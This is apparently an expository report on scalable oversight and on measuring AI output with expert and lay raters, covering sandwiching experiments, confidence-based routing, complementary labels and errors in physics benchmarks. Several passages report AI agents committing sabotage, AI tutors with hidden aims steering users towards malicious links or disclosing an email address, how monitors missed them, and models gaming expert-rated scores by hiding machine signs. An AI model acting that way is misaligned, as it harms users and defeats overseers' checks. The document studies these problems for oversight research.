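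To separate these explanations, researchers could ask trained readers after each choice which passage they thought AI wrote, then look at the pairs where they guessed wrong. If readers still preferred the human passage when they thought AI wrote it, recognizing AI text could not explain their preference. Researchers could also insert typical AI phrases into human passages and truthfully label the passages as human work. Readers who still rated these passages lower would be objecting to the phrases themselves, though the test couldn't show whether the phrases are bad or only unfashionable.

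The medical students made errors because they read outside knowledge of the subject into sentences. A bias against recognisable AI text would instead be a reaction to the text's origin. Developers would also find it hard to notice. If the experts' ratings were also the reference standard, a model could score better just by hiding signs that a machine wrote the text.

### How steadily experts apply their own standards

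The trained readers' explanations are useful only if they describe how the readers really chose. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. They studied nine experts, three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, who had rated the technical validity, innovativeness, market size and other qualities of business proposals generated from patents.

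About three months later, the experts scored some proposals again. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of scores, and there could have been as few as eight. The result shows that experts can change their minds about the same work, but it is a poor estimate of how often they do. No score moved by more than one point, so the experts were not judging at random.

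The team also asked the experts to write down their criteria, then tried to make a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, reproduce each expert's scores. They first adjusted the model using the expert's background and example scores. When they added the stated criteria, the model matched the scores less often for seven of the nine experts, equally often for one and more often for one. Adding the experts' reasoning about sample proposals also reduced matches for seven.

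The experts may have relied on judgements they could not put into words. They also explained their scores only after giving them, as the psychiatrists did, and may have made their reasoning sound neater than it was. But the model was small and may have made poor use of the extra text, and a person given the same criteria might have predicted the scores better. The study is a reason not to treat an expert's explanation as a full account of her judgement, though it doesn't show that the explanation is false.

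The readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study judged each pair once, so their consistency over time is unknown. Having them judge some pairs again a few months later would show how much more trained and general readers disagree with each other than with their own earlier judgments.

### Choosing for ordinary readers

Most people who read a translation can't read the original, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to its accuracy. A fluent sentence that reverses the meaning of a warning may please them more than a clumsy one that gets it right. Professional translators should therefore decide whether the meaning is correct, while ordinary readers are better placed to say whether the translation is clear to them.

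Fiction is different because much of its purpose is enjoyment. If a story is for the general public and most of its readers prefer the AI version, a trained reader's dislike of it is not enough to show that those readers are wrong. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

But that majority is narrow, and general readers hardly agree with one another. Before fine-tuning, their kappa for writing quality was only 0.08. Training a model on the average preference would overlook these differences in taste. It would make more sense to offer different styles or let readers choose.

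Single short passages also can't show what people would think after reading a lot of the same prose. Striking metaphors may please a reader at first but annoy her by the tenth page. Trained readers could tire of such habits sooner, in which case their complaints would predict what other readers would come to dislike.

Developers could test this by having experts find possible faults and lay readers confirm them, as in the DBpedia study. Trained readers would list the habits they dislike, and editors would remove those habits from half of a set of longer stories. Each general reader would then read several stories, either all edited or all unedited, and say whether they wanted another. If the habits made no difference even after a hundred pages, a developer writing for the public could reasonably ignore the complaint.

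## Non-experts with AI assistance, measured against experts

Most of the workflows so far rely on an expert who can tell a real fault from a false alarm, but AI systems may come to work on problems where nobody knows enough to do that. Sandwiching, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests whether people could still supervise such systems. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end.

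Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, give the example of medical advice. People with no medical training would try to make a language model give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. Once they thought they had succeeded, clinicians would judge the model's advice and compare it with advice from a model that clinicians had supervised.

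Sandwiching differs from pairing lay raters with experts because the expert takes no part in the work. If CrowdSolve had solved a case, the experts in the room might have been responsible. A good score in a sandwiching experiment has to come from the non-experts and the model, which matters if people later use the method where no expert is good enough. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, users without enough software expertise to specify or check what they want try to steer a model towards it, and an expert who took no part in producing the result judges how close they came.

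### An early test with exam questions and stories

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys in place of experts. The four-option questions came from MMLU, which contains exam questions from school to professional level, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading a QuALITY story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes per question. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that often made mistakes.

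| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either the model alone or people without it, but worse than the experts. The "experts" on QuALITY were people with no time limit, so this half of the study compares hurried readers with unhurried ones.

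The study was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues dropped a fifth participant from each task who had scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%). This was reasonable because the design requires participants who know less than the model, but it also removed the people whom the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, feedback that a real supervisor wouldn't have.

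Their confidence was also a poor guide to which answers needed checking. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. A supervisor who checked only the less confident answers would have missed about 16 wrong ones.

### Knowledge the model lacked

Bowman and colleagues' participants credited their success partly to cross-examining the model, for example by asking about each option separately. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found little sign that this helped on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they didn't consult the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the gain may have come from participants simply giving their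 own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't.

The lengths of the conversations don't prove this, since people ask more about harder questions, but rough arithmetic makes it plausible. A participant who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among the four options on the rest would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or 57%, the same as the real participants scored without the model. If she instead copied the model whenever she didn't know, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, she would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%. She would match the assisted participants' score without cross-examining the model at all. The calculation is generous, because it assumes that she always recognises when she knows an answer and that the model does no worse on the questions she finds hard.

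If she knows a share k of the answers and the model is right on a share m, her advantage over the model under these assumptions is

k + (1 − k)m − m = k(1 − m).

With k at 0.43, she is 18 percentage points more accurate than a model that is right 57% of the time, but only 2 points more accurate than one that is right 95% of the time. The advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer everything she can. In a longer version of the paper from 2025, Recchia and colleagues also say this advantage shrinks as models improve.

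The explanation doesn't work for QuALITY, where participants couldn't have known the stories' plots in advance and the length of a conversation had no clear relation to accuracy. Participants asked the model for a quotation or an unusual word, then searched the story for it. QuALITY is therefore the better evidence that people can supervise a model that has read more than they have, at least when they can check its claims against a text.

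### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants probably could not answer. The two-option questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language). The model answered 75% of them correctly, so anyone who always copied its answers would score 75%.

In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. They scored 69%, or 73% if they had first read the model's arguments for both options. For each person, the model's initial answer was wrong on exactly one of the four questions, and only 72 people got that question right, fewer than the roughly 96 expected from random guessing. In 40 of those 72 cases, participants had drawn contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together from several replies, so questioning the model did help some people.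 Those who had read both arguments also did better when the model's initial answer was wrong, though this finding was exploratory.

The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, a participant

1. gave a probability for each option;
2. read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always;
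3. revised the probability;
4. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI;
5. gave a final probability.

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Separately, ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI output.

| What people had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, with no person involved | 75% |
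| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its research questions and online research | 73% |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% |

After about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answers. When GPT-4 was wrong, their research on average made them more confident in its answer. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But evidence that people weigh correctly should, on average, make them less sure of a false answer.

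Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Participants' comments fit this explanation, as many took a failure to find anything against the AI's answer as support for it. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." But a lack of contrary evidence means little when the person searching doesn't know what such evidence would look like. The AI suggested research questions, but for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of these suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

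Another possible explanation is that GPT-4, because it learned from text on the internet, made mistakes on questions where easily found pages are misleading. Both main groups saw its answer before doing their research, so comparing them can't show how much the answer biased the search. A fairer test would have half the participants research first and see the AI's answer afterwards.

Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the same AI answers may have pulled people in the main experiment towards the model's own score of 75%, which would help weak researchers but hold back strong ones. Ten people are too few to establish this, but such an effect would be a serious problem for oversight, which depends on somebody noticing what the model has missed.

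Recchia and colleagues say that the lack of improvement applies only to the simple methods they tested on two-option questions, and is little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They add that expert judges might be less biased. Participants in a second wave received $15 for each correct answer and also became more confident in wrong answers, so lack of effort is probably not the main cause. The models date from 2023, but the bias is human, and people may find it harder to doubt a model that is right more often.

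### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

In these experiments, every person saw every AI answer, including those that needed no checking. A different approach gives people only the cases that are difficult for the AI. It aims for human-AI complementarity, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. But in a review of 106 experiments cited by Recchia and colleagues, combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with, which is a reason to look for cases where they are.

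Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, split the fact-checking of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models between an AI rater and lay raters. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence's accuracy 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict, so if 45 of 50 valid runs agreed, the confidence was 0.90. When confidence was above 0.62, the AI's verdict stood. When it was below, a majority of several lay raters decided.

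The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly and the lay majority 80.6%, so replacing the AI with people everywhere would have lowered accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the lay raters. The table shows the approximate number of correct verdicts.

| | AI decides all | People decide when the AI is unsure | The same, with evidence to help them |
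|---|---|---|---|
| 1,638 sentences, AI confident | 1,513 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| 280 sentences, AI unsure | 169 | 200 | 237 |
| Total correct | 1,682 | 1,713 | 1,750 |

The gain is the share of items that go to people, multiplied by how much more accurate people are on those items. Here that is 0.146 × (0.713 − 0.605), or 1.6 percentage points, which brings accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues picked the cut-off because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences might be slightly smaller.

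AI assistance raised accuracy further, to 91.3%, but only when it was limited to search results and quotations from web pages. Raters who saw this evidence without the AI's verdict did better than unaided raters when the verdict was right (79% against 71%) and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the verdict was right, but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. This fits Recchia and colleagues' findings and suggests giving reviewers the evidence but withholding the verdict as a precaution.

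The benefit had disappeared by a later round, by which time the same pool of raters had more practice and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75% to 83%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate. An organisation would have to keep testing whether its assistance still helped.

Routing by confidence also leaves the AI's high-confidence mistakes uncorrected. No person read 1,638 of the sentences, and the AI got about 125 of those wrong. These mistakes made up roughly three-quarters of all the errors that remained after people had decided the other sentences with the help of evidence.

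### A harder set of tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), also led by Jain, tested whether the approach works beyond fact-checking. More than 400 lay raters and GPT-5-mini answered questions from a range of existing tests. The team adjusted both sides' stated confidence to match how often they had been right on a separate set of questions. The table gives the results for one version of the routing, in which the human majority decided only if the people were confident enough and the AI was not.

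| Task | Items | People | AI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist academic questions) | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
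| Hidden Agenda (AI tutors, some with a secret aim) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (AI agents, some committing sabotage) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies (AI assistants, some promoting falsehoods) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The overall gain of 0.4 points amounts to four extra correct answers, three in FACTS Search and one in GPQA Diamond. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

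People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Even a perfect router, which always chose the correct side, would have raised accuracy only about nine points above the AI's own, and the actual router achieved less than a twentieth of that gain. The AI's confidence was a poor guide for routing because it was often just as high when the AI was wrong. On the three tests of deception, confidence did not help separate right answers from wrong ones, since a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time.

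These are also the tests most like real oversight, since the task is to judge whether an AI assistant is behaving suspiciously. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation that the AI missed, such as a tutor steering a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. A router could therefore assign cases by type of threat instead of by confidence. But the researchers saw this pattern after the fact, in 100 conversations of which the AI had misjudged only 15. In SHADE-Arena, about two-thirds of the transcripts contained sabotage, so answering "suspicious" every time would have beaten both the people and the AI.

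Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on the items where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's. It rose by 17 points when the AI's preferred answer was right, but by only 5 points, which could have been chance, when that answer was wrong. People had mostly learned to accept good suggestions, and an organisation could get the same benefit more cheaply by using the AI alone.

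In the other kind, the AI split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was sure of and passed the rest to people. This helped with questions that require looking up several facts in turn, but it failed on all 17 deception items. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to make the user click a malicious link. The assisting AI split the problem into ten questions about subjects such as weeds and keeping cats away, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The people checking never had the chance to notice the deception, as with a clue missing from the drawing in GroundTruth.

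Xu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is routing and assistance, not people's accuracy. This is true of the low-confidence items, where perfect routing between the AI and unaided people would have raised accuracy from 38% to 53%. Over the whole set, however, the nine-point ceiling depends on what the people know. They were all lay raters, who got one question in eight right on Humanity's Last Exam. Better routing can't send a question to someone who knows the answer if no one in the pool does. The team acknowledges that results with experts could be very different, particularly on the specialist questions.

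### What a route to an expert would need

A natural extension is to let the router also send items to an expert. The AI would decide the items it handles well, lay raters would decide those they judge better than the AI, and the expert would decide the rest. None of these studies tested such a system, but their results suggest what it would need.

A system that refers cases to experts would need to predict whether the AI or the expert will be right. Low confidence shows at most that the AI may be wrong, not that an expert would do better. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates two reasons for an LLM judge to be uncertain. The judge may lack information that experts have, in which case their labels will help. Or the experts may disagree among themselves, as the psychiatrists did, in which case another label adds one more opinion. Lail's method estimates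 both kinds of uncertainty from existing expert labels. On a set of real human disagreements, ranking items by the first kind of uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking them by total uncertainty, for the same number of expert labels. However, choosing the items with the fewest labels worked as well. Lail also found that the judge's stated confidence did not predict its actual error.

The router would also have to account for costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lay panel costs $5 per item and is right 71% of the time, while an expert costs $100 and is right 90% of the time. Sending 100 items to the expert instead of the panel would cost an extra $9,500 and prevent 19 errors, or $500 per error prevented. Only serious errors would justify that expense. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of when AI content moderators should refer a case to people, uses fixed costs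 for reviews and errors but acknowledges that real costs vary with the severity of the error and the reviewer's expertise.

Experts would have to read a random sample of the items about which everyone is confident, as they would with outputs that lay raters pass. About one in 13 of the AI's confident verdicts in Jain and colleagues' data was wrong, so the sample would turn up errors fairly quickly. Items on which the AI and lay raters agree would still be eligible for the sample. *JABER* (2026), which deals with biases that human and AI labellers share, points out that existing routing methods don't directly address how to verify a label when such a bias is present. Methods for choosing which crowd answers an expert should check don't directly address this either if the expert shares the bias.

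Finally, the expert has to be better than the AI at finding faults, which is no longer a safe assumption. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects worked solutions to difficult problems, with experts' notes on the errors in the flawed ones. It compares models with human experts on two tasks: judging whether a solution is sound, and naming the error if it isn't. The table shows the results for the second task, with the best model for each subject.

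| Subject | Best model named the error | Experts named the error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
| Arguments about computer code | 77% | 60% |

The medical comparison understates the clinician's ability. The reference standard drew on several clinicians, so a single one could be marked down for a defensible disagreement. The researchers also chose adversarial questions and used an LLM judge to decide whether two descriptions of an error matched. But in surgery, three clinicians together did only about as well as the best model, and the models tested were from 2025.

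Such results make sandwiching harder to apply, because it requires experts who clearly know more than the model. They also suggest that the third route should often use a panel of experts. Panel members can catch one another's mistakes, and when a question crosses several fields, they may be able to rule out answers that no single specialist could.

The reviewers, whether people or models, should also have to say what is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* includes arguments that correctly judge whether a piece of code is faulty but give bad reasons. The best model identified the flaw in the reasoning in 40% of them, and the human programmers did so in 26%. Reviewers who agree with a conclusion are apparently less likely to examine the reasoning behind it, so a router that records only verdicts would count many of these arguments as sound.

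## Problems that cross several fields: specialists rule out wrong answers

An expert is a lay rater outside her own field, and on problems that cross several fields, every available expert may be one. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 research problems from across theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval* (2026), and they doubted that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. Sandwiching needs an expert who can score the final result, and there may be no such expert for problems that cross several fields.

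*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking specialists to rule out wrong answers when they can't identify the right one. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may be sure that the heart is not the cause. One such judgment provides little evidence about whether an AI's diagnosis is right, but researchers can combine many to estimate how often the AI is right.

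### From exclusions to accuracy

In Yin and colleagues' procedure, each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is in her field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer (an ordinary label), while a "no" only rules out the answer in her field (a complementary label).

Let A be the AI's accuracy and h the share of exclusions that hit the AI's answer. When the AI is right, a correct exclusion can't hit its answer. When the AI is wrong, which happens in a share 1 − A of cases, its answer is one of K − 1 wrong options. The specialist is equally likely to have excluded any of them, so she hits the AI's answer with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

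h = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1)h.

With four options, if 5% of exclusions hit the AI's answer, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 0.85. Yin and colleagues use the equivalent formula (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where K is the number of options, h is the share of exclusions that hit the AI's answer, and q = 1 − h is the share that miss it. The AI in this example avoids 95% of the exclusions but is right only 85% of the time, because a wrong answer is not excluded two times in three.

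An exclusion carries less information than an ordinary label, so the estimate needs more of them. With n labels of either kind, the variances of the two estimates are

ordinary labels: A(1 − A)/n

exclusions: (K − 1)²h(1 − h)/n = (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n.

Dividing the second by the first gives 1 + (K − 2)/A. For four options and an accuracy of 0.85, the ratio is 1 + 2/0.85, or about 3.4, so matching the precision of 300 ordinary labels takes about 1,000 exclusions. The ratio rises quickly as the number of options grows or the AI's accuracy falls. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 71 exclusions to replace one ordinary label.

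### Combining the two kinds of label

The procedure produces both kinds of label, and discarding either would waste data. Suppose an evaluator asks one specialist about each of 1,000 four-option questions and gets 250 confirmations and 750 exclusions. The AI is right on 215 of the 250 confirmed questions, which gives an accuracy estimate of 0.86. The specialists rule out the AI's answer in 40 of the 750 exclusions, which gives an estimate of 0.84.

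Yin and colleagues offer two ways to combine these. One is a weighted average in which the more precise estimate counts for more:

weight on the ordinary estimate = variance of the exclusion estimate / sum of the two variances.

Here the weight is 0.56 and the combined estimate is 0.851. The other method, maximum likelihood, gives the accuracy that makes both counts most probable, which is also 0.851. The standard error of the combined estimate is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the ordinary labels alone and 2.5 for the exclusions alone.

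An evaluator testing only one AI could get a more precise estimate by matching the specialist to the AI's answer instead of choosing one at random. If the AI answers "heart disease", the cardiologist's yes or no settles whether it is right. Asking the matching specialist every time would reduce the standard error to about 1.1 points for the same 1,000 questions. But when the specialist is chosen at random, the labels don't depend on any AI's answers, so they can be used to score any number of systems. The specialist also gets no hint of what the AI said, and so has no reason to go along with it.

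### Tests with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues tested the formulas on multiple-choice exams, mostly with a small model, GPT-5-nano. The table gives the estimated accuracy in per cent, with the standard error in brackets. The middle columns use 300 labels of each kind (120 for GPQA). The combined estimate uses the same ordinary labels, plus K − 1 exclusions for each of them.

| Test | Options | Ordinary labels | Exclusions | Combined, weighted | Full answer key |
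|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 10 | 78.3 (2.4) | 77.0 (8.0) | 78.0 (1.8) | 78.0 |
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 4 | 92.9 (1.5) | 92.7 (2.7) | 91.9 (1.1) | 92.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4 | 64.2 (4.4) | 59.2 (9.4) | 65.1 (3.3) | 59.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5 | 47.6 (2.9) | 48.4 (7.7) | 44.9 (2.4) | 44.2 |

Estimates from the exclusions alone are close to the right figure on average, but their standard errors are about two to three times as large. The combined estimate varies less than the estimate from ordinary labels alone, as expected with so much extra data, but on GPQA it was still more than five points too high.

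Two further tests came closer to the intended use. In one, the AI sorted Japanese companies' financial reports into 16 industries, each of which could have its own analyst. With the original 496 reports, exclusions alone gave an estimated accuracy of 10.8%, with a standard error of 16.5 points, which made the estimate useless. Extending the set to 3,269 reports reduced the standard error to 5.9 points, and adding the ordinary labels reduced it to 2.6. In the other test, the AI sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and the combined estimate of its accuracy was 69.7%, with a standard error of 0.7 points.

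The team also used exclusions to improve AI systems. ADAS and AFlow are programs that design workflows for AI agents by trial and error, normally using correct answers to score each attempt. When scored on exclusions instead, both found workflows that beat the hand-designed ones on all three tests. Yin and colleagues tried two scores, the share of exclusions avoided and the accuracy estimated from it, and reported whichever worked better. On GPQA, ADAS reached 47.2% with the share and 42.4% with the estimate. The team attributes the gap to the estimate's larger variance, but the estimate only rescales the share, so both scores rank any two workflows in the same order. Luck, or the program's sensitivity to the size of a score, seems a likelier cause.

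No specialist took part in any of these experiments. The researchers made the exclusions from the answer keys, so every exclusion was correct and random. The results confirm the mathematics and show how many labels the formula needs, but not whether real cardiologists or analysts would behave as it requires.

### How habit breaks the estimate

The formula assumes that specialists exclude the AI's wrong answers as often as any other wrong answers. This may not be true, because an AI's mistakes are often plausible. A cardiologist can easily rule out heart disease in a patient with an itchy rash but may hesitate when the patient is short of breath, which is also when an AI is more likely to wrongly diagnose heart disease. If she skips the questions she finds hard, the missing exclusions will be the ones that would have revealed the AI's mistakes.

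The table shows the estimate for an AI with four options and a true accuracy of 85%. The rates of bias and error are invented.

| How specialists exclude options | h | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly and at random | 0.050 | 85% |
| The AI's wrong answers half as often as chance | 0.025 | 92.5% |
| The AI's wrong answers twice as often as chance | 0.100 | 70% |
| At random, but 4% of exclusions hit the correct answer | 0.082 | 75.4% |

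In the second row, half of the AI's errors go undetected because of habit. Collecting more labels makes this worse in one respect, because it narrows the uncertainty around a wrong estimate. With 10,000 exclusions, the standard error would be about half a point, but the estimate would still be 7.5 points too high.

The last row involves only occasional mistakes, not a habit. These mistakes lower the estimate so much because the formula multiplies every false hit by K − 1. With ten options, the same 4% error rate would reduce the estimate to 55%.

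Both problems appear when real people make exclusions. For *CLImage* (2023), Wang, Mai and colleagues showed crowdworkers a picture with four randomly chosen labels and asked them to pick one that was wrong. In one set of pictures, workers tended to exclude animal labels when they saw a vehicle and vehicle labels when they saw an animal. An AI is more likely to confuse a cat with a dog than with an aeroplane, so such exclusions would seldom rule out its wrong answers. Workers also ruled out the correct label in 2.8% to 5.2% of exclusions, depending on the set.

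These lay raters chose freely among several labels. Yin and colleagues remove that choice by asking each specialist about only one option. They warn that the formula would not hold if people were asked for the most plausible wrong option. Asking about one option is a real safeguard, but it doesn't help if specialists skip hard questions or wrongly confirm a tempting answer. The team acknowledges that handling biased and uncertain replies needs further work.

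Bias in the exclusions is less harmful when its pattern is known. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately limited the exclusions for each group of similar images to four candidates. An image classifier trained on these exclusions reached 46% accuracy on 100 classes, compared with 6% for a standard method. Methods that correct for such bias use a table of how often each true answer leads to each exclusion. Researchers often estimate this table from a few correctly labelled examples per class, which are hard to get for problems that no one person can solve.

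The confirmed answers can partly solve this problem. In the example of 1,000 questions, the AI was wrong on 35 of the 250 questions whose answers a specialist had confirmed. The evaluator could show each of those 35 wrong answers to the specialist whose field covers it, without mentioning the confirmation or the AI. If the specialists rejected only half of them, the evaluator would know that exclusions were missing many of the AI's errors. This check works only if the confirmed answers are correct.

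### When the expert's own answer is wrong

Every method so far eventually treats a specialist's answer as the truth, but Chandra and colleagues found that specialists make mistakes even on their own problems. Their contributors supplied unpublished problems with known solutions, and each problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The team turned the answers into numbers that are hard to guess and compared them with the AI's. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right with web access and 46 without.

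The score first looked lower because the team had marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. The team then examined those answers more closely and consulted the experts who had written the problems. The original solutions contained subtle errors, and once the experts had corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many there were.

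The AI disagreed with the experts, and the team found the errors because it took this unusual objection seriously. The physicists could settle it by redoing a calculation, which a psychiatrist judging a chatbot's reply can't do.

Such errors are also common in published tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physics PhD students review 250 answers by GPT-5.6-Sol that the graders of four physics tests had marked wrong. The students blamed a faulty question or reference answer in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in only 12. For the expert-written physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the question or reference answer was at fault in 86 of 98 cases.

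One of these questions asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. The reference answer was −√2, but the correct answer is 2 − √2. The expert had derived the right expression and then made an arithmetic error at the end. Since 1 − cos θ is never negative, the ratio can't be either, so someone who remembered school trigonometry could have seen that the reference answer was wrong even if they couldn't solve the problem.

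The reviewers saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, which may have inclined them to side with the model. They also disagreed on 56 of the 196 questions that two people reviewed. But in 34 of those, both reviewers found the model not at fault and differed only over whether to blame the test or the grader. Even if the model had been wrong in the other 22, most of the 250 rejections would still have been mistaken.

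More seriously, these reviewers looked only at answers that the graders had rejected, so they could not find mistakes that an expert and the AI shared. Some contributors to *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

For two other physics tests, Ansari and colleagues had specialists check every question in the sample, regardless of the model's answer. The specialists found faults in 30 of 50 questions in one test and 21 of 56 in the other. The team asked them to outline their own approach to each problem before reading any reference solution. The same precaution would be useful when checking a random sample of the 49 problems on which Astra and the experts agree, but each problem could take a specialist up to a day, so even ten could take two working weeks.
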